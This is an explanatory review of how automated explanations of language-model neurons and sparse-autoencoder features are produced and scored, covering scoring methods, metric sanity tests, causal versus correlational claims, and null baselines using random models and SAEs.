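# Testing and filtering automated explanations of language models

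## What do automated explanations of a language model claim?

Automated explanation uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what some part of another language model represents or does, or why that model behaves as it does. A typical result is a phrase such as "references to the 1980s", attached to one of several hundred thousand internal units. Researchers turned to automation because there are too many units for people to inspect by hand. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs. The descriptions are easy to produce and often read well. It is harder to tell whether they are right, partly because a single phrase can stand for several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

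### The parts that explanations describe

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares them to the firing patterns of a brain because they are the natural place to look to understand the computation, but are hard to decode.

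In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a neuron as a single dimension inside a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that transforms each token's numbers separately. A neuron is active on a token when its value is positive. Attention heads, the other main kind of component, carry information from one position in the text to another. A single neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text, rather than standing for one concept. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and a one-line description can't adequately explain such a neuron.

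The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. A circuit is a set of connected components (neurons, heads or features) that together carry out a task. One much-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

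### The explain-and-score pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the standard procedure. It applied OpenAI's GPT-4 to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 received excerpts of text on which a neuron was active, together with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. It then received the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

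The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure, now on SAE features instead of neurons. In their version, Paulo and colleagues run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. An explainer model then sees 40 short excerpts per feature and writes an explanation, which a scorer model uses to sort other excerpts by whether the feature is active. They estimate that explaining a million features costs $200. Sorting excerpts takes less compute than predicting a number for every token, and other projects have adopted it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark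 for comparing SAEs, tests each explanation on only fourteen sequences: ten random ones, two on which the feature is most active, and two sampled in proportion to its activation. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the procedure to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token.

Each of these scores is observational: the model runs without intervention, and the score measures how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that even high-scoring explanations were "simply describing a correlation". Its example was a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and an explanation that mentions only full stops fits both.

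### Four claims in one sentence

An automated explanation such as "this feature represents years" could mean that the feature is active when years appear in the text (the activity claim), or that activating the feature makes the model write about years (the output claim). It could also mean that the model uses the feature to compute an answer that depends on the year (the use claim), or that changing the year in the prompt would change what the model does (the prompt claim). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions for sentiment. A feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and these need different tests.

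The activity claim is that the feature is active on years and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) express this as a neuron being active on all and only the strings that the explanation picks out. Observation is enough to test this if the test includes text that could prove the explanation wrong, such as prices and page numbers. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected active excerpts. They ask for correct predictions on unseen excerpts, both active and inactive, and for strong support they also ask for tests on near misses and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The score should also be compared with a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing real to explain, or when the explanation is random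 or absent. Huang and colleagues obtained one by pairing explanations with randomly chosen neurons.

Even an explanation's claim about when a neuron is active can be ambiguous. For example, the explanation "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", from the GPT-2 XL set, leaves unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the explanations in that set contain the words "related to". Testers have to decide what such a phrase covers before they can test the explanation.

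The evidence for the output claim comes from steering, which means raising a feature's activation, usually to a fixed high value, while the model generates text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) steer a model as it continues open-ended openings such as "I think". They then have a judge model pick which of three sets of continuations fits the description. One set comes from steering the described feature, and the other two come from steering random features. A feature can promote text quite different from the text it is active on. One feature in their study is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, but amplifying it brings up the concept of war. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Paulo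 and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features picked for how well their activity matches a concept are relatively poor at steering towards it, even when they look relevant.

Steering shows what a feature can do when someone forces it on. The use claim is about what the feature does when the model runs normally, and two other interventions help test that. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activations and lets the rest of the computation continue. An interchange intervention replaces the feature's activation on one input with its value on another. The interchange test is more specific because it tests whether the model gives a particular predicted answer, whereas ablation may show only that removing the feature disrupted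 the model.

Huang and colleagues describe how to test the claim that a unit represents years. The model must first be able to complete prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" correctly. The experimenter then runs that prompt again, changing only the unit's value to the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses this unit to carry the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the unit does not carry the year for this task. They consider a correct prediction on one task strong evidence for the explanation. A failure is weaker evidence against it, because the unit might matter in some other task, though confidence should fall with each failure.

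The prompt claim is the easiest to test, and testing it requires no access to the model's internals. The experimenter changes 2023 to 2000 in the prompt, leaves every other word alone, and compares the outputs. This tests most of what an explanation of a whole behaviour claims ("the model answered this way because of the date"), but it is weak evidence for an explanation of a feature. A model that answers questions about years must respond to the year somehow, and the test doesn't show which of its many thousands of features are responsible.

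*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The paper uses the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the prompts tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. What would have happened on one particular prompt if the activations had been different is a counterfactual question, which belongs on the top rung. On this scheme, the explain-and-score pipeline is on the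 lowest rung. Its scores support the activity claim, but readers tend to read much more into the explanations.

### Encoded and used

The difference between the activity claim and the use claim reflects a more general distinction between encoding a property and using it. Activations encode a property if someone can recover it from them, and the model uses the property if its later computation depends on that information. Researchers usually recover a property with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict it from the activations. A successful probe is weak evidence of use, because it can detect any of the large amount of information that the model took in from the text or computed as a by-product.

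Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information encoded in single neurons of multilingual models overlapped with the information the models used, but was not the same. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to grammatical attributes such as number and gender, then altered the top-ranked ones to see whether the models' predictions changed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar difference for features in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They compared the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe to the 100 features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The two lists had only 12 features in common, though this was well above chance.

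*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) provides a cleaner case, because it studies tiny models trained on strings of nested brackets, where the right answer at every step is known. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet ablating the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder variants of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket ruined accuracy. Anyone relying on the probe alone would therefore have got the mechanism wrong. The depth signal may still play some part, since further interventions suggest that the attention mechanism draws on it. These two-layer models are also much simpler than commercial ones.

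Saying that a model's activations "represent" a property arguably claims more than that the model uses them. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. The last condition is needed to explain errors. For example, if a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if a state inside the model can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one. The interchange test on years deliberately creates this kind of error.

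### A label that is wrong

An invented example shows how some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a feature's activation simply grows with the length of the current sentence. Its most active excerpts come from contracts, statutes and court judgments, because lawyers write long sentences. The explainer sees these excerpts and writes "legal language". The scorer then has to tell a few contracts from a random sample of web pages. It gets nearly all of them right, so the explanation receives a high score.

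The activity claim fits that sample but fails on a better one, where the feature is active on a rambling sentence about gardening and inactive on "The contract is void." Correlations of this kind can also make probe results misleading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe that seems to find grammatical categories may be detecting the identity of individual words.

The output claim fails. Steering makes the model end its sentences early, as it would if they were already long, and nothing in the resulting short sentences would lead a judge model to match them with "legal language". To test the use claim, the experimenter asks the model whether a passage comes from a contract or a recipe, and swaps the feature's value between the two passages. The answer stays the same, so the model does not use the feature to recognise legal text. The ablation result is easier to misread. Removing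 the feature makes the model's own sentences run too long, because the model uses it to determine when to end a sentence. A researcher who noted only that ablation "had an effect" might count this as evidence for the label.

The prompt claim is true. Replacing the contract with a recipe whose sentences are just as long changes the model's answer, because the model uses other features to recognise legal text. The model's behaviour therefore matches the label, but this feature does not contribute to it.

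### Judging the explanation and judging the score

"Legal language" is a plausible explanation because it convinces people who look at the excerpts, but it is not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Asking a person to check the label against the same excerpts would not help, because they would see the same contracts as the explainer and agree. Feldhus and Kopf observe that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

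Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, a model could get from 2023 to 2024 by adding one or by recalling a memorised pair. The explanation "it adds one" gives the right output in both cases, but it is explanatorily faithful only if the model does the addition.

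A score is reliable if it stays about the same when irrelevant choices change, such as which excerpts the scorer sees or how someone words its instructions. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The score for "legal language" might be very reliable, giving nearly the same number with fresh contracts and a different scorer. It is also a valid measure of how well the label sorts contracts from ordinary web pages. But it is not a valid measure of whether the model uses the feature to recognise legal text, and repeating the test would not reveal that mistake.

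## How is an explanation scored against a feature's activity?

If an explanation correctly describes when a feature is active, a reader should be able to use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Every observational score compares such predictions with the feature's real activity. The methods differ in what the scorer has to guess and in how they choose the text. The choice of text matters at least as much, because a wrong explanation can get a perfect score if nothing in the test contradicts it.

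### Simulation

In simulation, OpenAI's original method, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token of an excerpt. Write aᵢ for the real activation at token i, sᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over the test. The score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation, around 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they have a perfect negative one. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction doesn't change it. This is useful because an explanation like "references to the 1980s" doesn't specify how large the activations should be.

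The test text usually mixes excerpts on which the unit is highly active with random ones. Random excerpts alone may contain hardly any activity to predict, because neurons are so rarely active (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability* course notes, 2024). OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and showed the explainer the 20 on which a neuron was most active. Its "top-and-random" score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with high activity and five chosen at random.

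This mixture favours explanations that are too broad. In a July 2024 post on scoring methods, the open-source research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the scorer will predict activity on every "stop" and can still get a high correlation. Simulation can also be too harsh. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored only 0.19 because the scorer had to guess which pieces of each URL the feature was active on.

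### Detection and fuzzing

For Paulo and colleagues, the more important question is whether a feature is active at all. They say a typical SAE feature is active on less than 0.01% of text, so most of the information about it concerns where it is *not* active. They therefore treat the explanation as a classifier that should separate active excerpts from inactive ones.

In detection, the scorer sees the explanation and five excerpts in random order, and answers 1 for each excerpt that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. Given an explanation about positions in American football, it should answer 1 for a caption about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a sentence about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The score is usually balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active excerpts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive ones that it rejects. Random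 guessing gives 0.5 on average. Paulo and colleagues use 100 inactive excerpts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. Detection doesn't test where in the excerpt the feature is active, so an explanation can score well if it identifies the right kind of text but the wrong token.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer again sees five excerpts, but some tokens are marked, and it has to judge whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, "tight end" would be correctly marked, but "about" and "men" in a sentence about line coaches would not. EleutherAI's version takes seven active excerpts from each tenth of the range, marks the active tokens in five of them, and marks randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The URL explanation scored 0.97 on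 this test because the scorer no longer had to find the right piece of the URL itself.

Fuzzing tends to miss context. Another of Paulo and colleagues' features is active mostly on "is", in sentences like "this is needed because". Its explanation described verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it was too vague for the scorer to tell which sentences would count. The wrongly marked items may also be a problem. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed badly on them, perhaps because the task was too hard. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines rules that use the marks as a shortcut.

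### Surprisal and embedding

Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and asks it no question. The base model reads the explanation followed by an excerpt, and the researcher records the probability it assigns to the excerpt. The researcher then repeats this with a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences", in place of the explanation. If x is the excerpt, z the explanation and z₀ the stock phrase, then

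information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation of a banking feature should make excerpts about banks easier to predict and leave other excerpts about as hard as before. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of the improvement in prediction. This is the probability that the improvement is larger for a randomly chosen active excerpt than for a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is again chance level. The method works only to the extent that a short description changes the model's predictions, and a description of some grammatical pattern may barely change them. Paulo and colleagues think their current setup could be improved.

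Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small embedding model turns the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The researcher ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the explanation and again computes an AUROC. This works badly when a feature responds to a specific word rather than a topic. For example, the explanation of a feature that is active on the word "plus" mentions logical operators and conjunctions. It scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus", but 0.43 on embedding, because an excerpt about installation costs or a Wonder Woman comic has little in common with a sentence about conjunctions. Conversely, an explanation about words that "indicate direction, movement, or progression" scored 0.74 on embedding, because most of the active excerpts mentioned motion,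 but 0.04 on simulation, because the scorer chose the wrong words.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which changes the feature's activation and therefore tests the output claim, not the activity claim.

### Cost and disagreement

The newer methods exist largely because simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

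| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |

All-at-once simulation predicts a feature's activity across a whole excerpt in one pass, using the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not give access to these probabilities. Without them, the scorer has to write out a prediction for every token, which takes about 47,000 output tokens per feature, compared with about 250 for fuzzing. Embedding scoring is far cheaper than any of these methods, at about $50. Both scorers in the table are old models and prices have changed, but the gap should remain because it comes from the number of tokens.

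The scores that take less compute are not interchangeable with simulation. Over 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Embedding and surprisal, however, correlated with each other at 0.79. This would make sense if fuzzing and simulation mostly measure whether an explanation picks out the right tokens, while the other scores mostly measure whether it picks out the right kind of text. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, with embedding as a quick first pass.

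*FADE* (2025), which combines four metrics, found that methods relying on only one, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that when metrics disagree about an explanation, users have no reliable guidance on which to prioritise. Even a single metric can give different results in different set-ups. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to pipeline choices.

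### Scores as comparisons of two vectors

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces NeuronEval, a framework for comparing scoring methods that look quite different. It uses two vectors of the same length. The activation vector a gives the unit's activation on each test item. The concept vector c gives the extent to which the explanation applies to each item, according to a person, a labelled dataset or a model. A score is some function of the two, s(a, c).

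Nineteen published evaluation methods fit this scheme. They differ in the metric, the source of c, the size of the items and the collection they come from. In simulation, the items are tokens, c holds the scorer's predictions, and the metric is Pearson correlation. In detection, the items are excerpts and c holds the scorer's ones and zeros. A common older practice was to show people the most active inputs and ask whether the explanation fits them, which in this scheme measures only recall.

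Their illustration is a neuron that is active on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the one for "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the one for "pet" is the same as the activation vector, and the one for "animal" is all ones. Three simple metrics compare them:

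- Recall is the share of the active items that the explanation covers.
- Precision is the share of the covered items on which the neuron is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of items that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are either.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
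| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", because "animal" also covers everything the neuron is active on. Precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right answer. (Some papers treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.)

### Two sanity tests for metrics

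Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Both start from a unit and its correct concept vector. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the ones in the concept vector, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds ones at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too general. Both changes make the explanation worse, so a sound metric should score it lower. A metric passed a test if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units. The team ran the tests on real units in vision and language models, and on idealised units that match a concept perfectly.

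| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU |
| Fail the missing-labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, mean activation difference |
| Fail the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
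| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |

The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the unit and the concept. Two further metrics gave inconclusive results.

Most of the failures occur because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 excerpts, and an explanation covers those 100 and 100 others. Half of the excerpts it covers are inactive, and its IoU is 0.5. But it still correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive excerpts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. That drop from a perfect score is too small for balanced accuracy to pass the test.

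This is a problem for most of the methods above, because detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy, and surprisal and embedding report AUROC. Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts doesn't help, because balanced accuracy depends only on the share of each group that the scorer gets right. Computing IoU on such a sample doesn't help either. Of 100 randomly chosen inactive excerpts, the explanation would wrongly cover only 0.1 on average, so the IoU would also be close to 1. Pearson correlation has the same weakness, since it passes when the items are a uniform random sample but fails on top-and-random ones. Even a good metric therefore works only if the test includes the text on which the explanation is wrong.

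Passing the sanity tests is necessary for a metric to be reliable but not sufficient, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. The results were essentially the same when they broadened explanations to real categories ("animals" for "dogs") instead of at random, which may better reflect how real explanations are too general. In a separate experiment, they took units with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and checked whether each metric ranked the correct explanations above the incorrect ones. Pearson correlation did best, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Cosine similarity came second, although it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

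### Errors that the test text hides

Huang and colleagues had already identified the sampling problem in OpenAI's scores in 2023. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. To expose this, the test must include "2001", which can only come from the five random excerpts, since the five top ones all contain "2000". If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

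1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, the error goes unnoticed in about 199 out of 200 tests, and the explanation can get a perfect score. Larger tests help only a little. With 100 random inactive excerpts, as in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, the chance of including "2001" is still about 10%. If it is included, one wrong answer in 100 would reduce the balanced accuracy only to 0.995.

The remedy is to sample from the explanation as well as from the feature. If the tester writes sentences about each year that the explanation covers, half of them will contain "2001", and the precision will be 0.5. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covered and put them into sentences, then tested whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus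 for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. In their manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with an F1 score of 0.56. On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of what the explanations covered, and the explanations missed half of what the neurons were active on. Many explanations were both too broad and too narrow. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, the original scores did not track quality, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

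These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since they concern GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues also used a stricter standard than OpenAI. They counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that explanations with such scores accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the low recall may therefore come from weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain. The low precision is harder to explain by weak activations, because it means the neurons were not even weakly active on text that the explanations covered.

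Newer work finds similar errors in SAE features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that scored over 0.9 on a standard automated test but were never active on newly generated text that should have activated them. Three of the eight may have stayed inactive because the generated passages began with the crucial words. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature explained as "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit this explanation did not activate the feature, which actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

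Tests on generated text penalise explanations that are too broad, while detection and fuzzing penalise ones that are too narrow, as Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes*. In EleutherAI's example, a model that writes sentences for the explanation "stop" might use "don't stop" each time, and the test would never reveal that the feature is also active after "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on generated text alone. They suggest using it to estimate precision and existing text to estimate recall, as Huang and colleagues did.

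Another option is to choose harder inactive excerpts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 excerpts on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. A random excerpt will rarely contain "stop", but one that activates a similar feature may well contain it in some other phrase. Using these excerpts also tests whether the explanation distinguishes the feature from similar ones, which ordinary detection does not. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that detection rewards generic explanations, which may be true of a whole group of features.

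The score also depends on the form of the excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compared natural text with passages stitched together from four snippets, some from the feature under test and the rest from other features. One scorer reached 0.476 on the stitched passages, 0.146 higher than on natural text, and 43 of the 49 features scored lower on natural text.

### Which examples the explainer sees

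The choice of examples also affects the explanation itself. The excerpts on which the feature is most active show the pattern most clearly, but they may all be of one kind, and an explainer that sees only those excerpts will then describe only that kind.

For example, when Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer one feature's top examples, it wrote "The concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. When they gave it examples from across the whole activation range, its explanation was broader and also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93. In general, explanations from top examples made the scorer better at rejecting inactive excerpts but worse at recognising active ones, especially where the activation was weak. A test that used only the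 most active excerpts would not have shown these differences.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, found the same trade-off in a more extreme form. They trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given feature, then gave an explainer the 16 most active of 64 such texts. The resulting explanations matched 38% of new active excerpts, against 71% for explanations based on ordinary text, but they also less often matched inactive ones. The researchers attribute the lower match rate to a lack of variety in the generated texts. That may not be the whole reason, because selecting the texts for variety instead of strength did not close the gap.

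Examples from the whole range can instead lead the explainer to be too vague. A second feature in Paulo and colleagues' study is most active on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer recognised this from the top examples, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. From the wider sample, it produced a vague statement about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI suggests this happens because weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's main concept. If the sample includes enough of them, the examples may share only ordinary grammar.

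On average the wider sample gave higher scores, but the food feature shows that this need not hold for every feature. Some projects now combine top examples with a wider sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, shows the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

No sampling method can make up for text that the corpus lacks. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, about 15% of the features in their larger SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active, so they had no activations to explain or score. A different corpus can also suggest a different explanation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT in which the top examples from three corpora led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of the same unit.

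When the explainer and the scorer draw on the same corpus, gaps in that corpus affect both. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and the scorer will have no excerpt that shows the mistake. To see how common such errors were, the researchers had language models convert some of their explanations into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the explanations were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

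## Can a wrong or empty explanation score well?

A score of 0.9 means little unless we know what the same procedure would give when there is nothing to find. Scores are usually compared with random guessing, which gives 0.5. That is a low standard, because a pipeline can beat guessing for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned, or even to the content of the explanation. Stricter null baselines run the pipeline on a model or an SAE that has learned little or nothing, check whether the test can be passed without reading the explanation, or check whether the same explanation fits other features just as well.

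### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which cannot predict text. One copy had the weights from before training began. In another, every weight matrix was replaced with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third had the same noise but kept the trained embeddings, the table that supplies the first list of numbers for each token.

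The team also needed a case in which the pipeline should fail completely, so they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred. As a result, even a common word had no consistent representation.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random one-layer models. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, a very small SAE reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard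 one, but its explanations scored about the same.

Many features of the random models respond to a single token. One is active on "small", another on "papers", and another on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest 2012". A feature in a late layer is active on the letters "lat", whether they occur in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. Explanations of such features can easily score well because the scorer only has to recognise one token. The explainer does not always identify this simple pattern. It described a feature active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" as responding to nouns for entities "having authority over something".

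Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t, the token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "Fest", and log k for one whose activation is spread evenly over k tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which is expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction.

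Looking at entropy and score together shows a difference that an average score over all features hides. In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. In the trained model, some features that were active on many different tokens still had explanations that scored well. Heap and colleagues describe the entropy analysis as preliminary. They conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

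### SAEs with random parts

A different baseline leaves the language model intact and stops part of the SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

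- With a frozen decoder, every direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which text activates a feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Most of the experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and then sorted 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per feature. Accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. On a test that edits the model's answers, one baseline scored 0.73, against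 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but the headline figures come from different baselines. These are the results for one common SAE design:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 |

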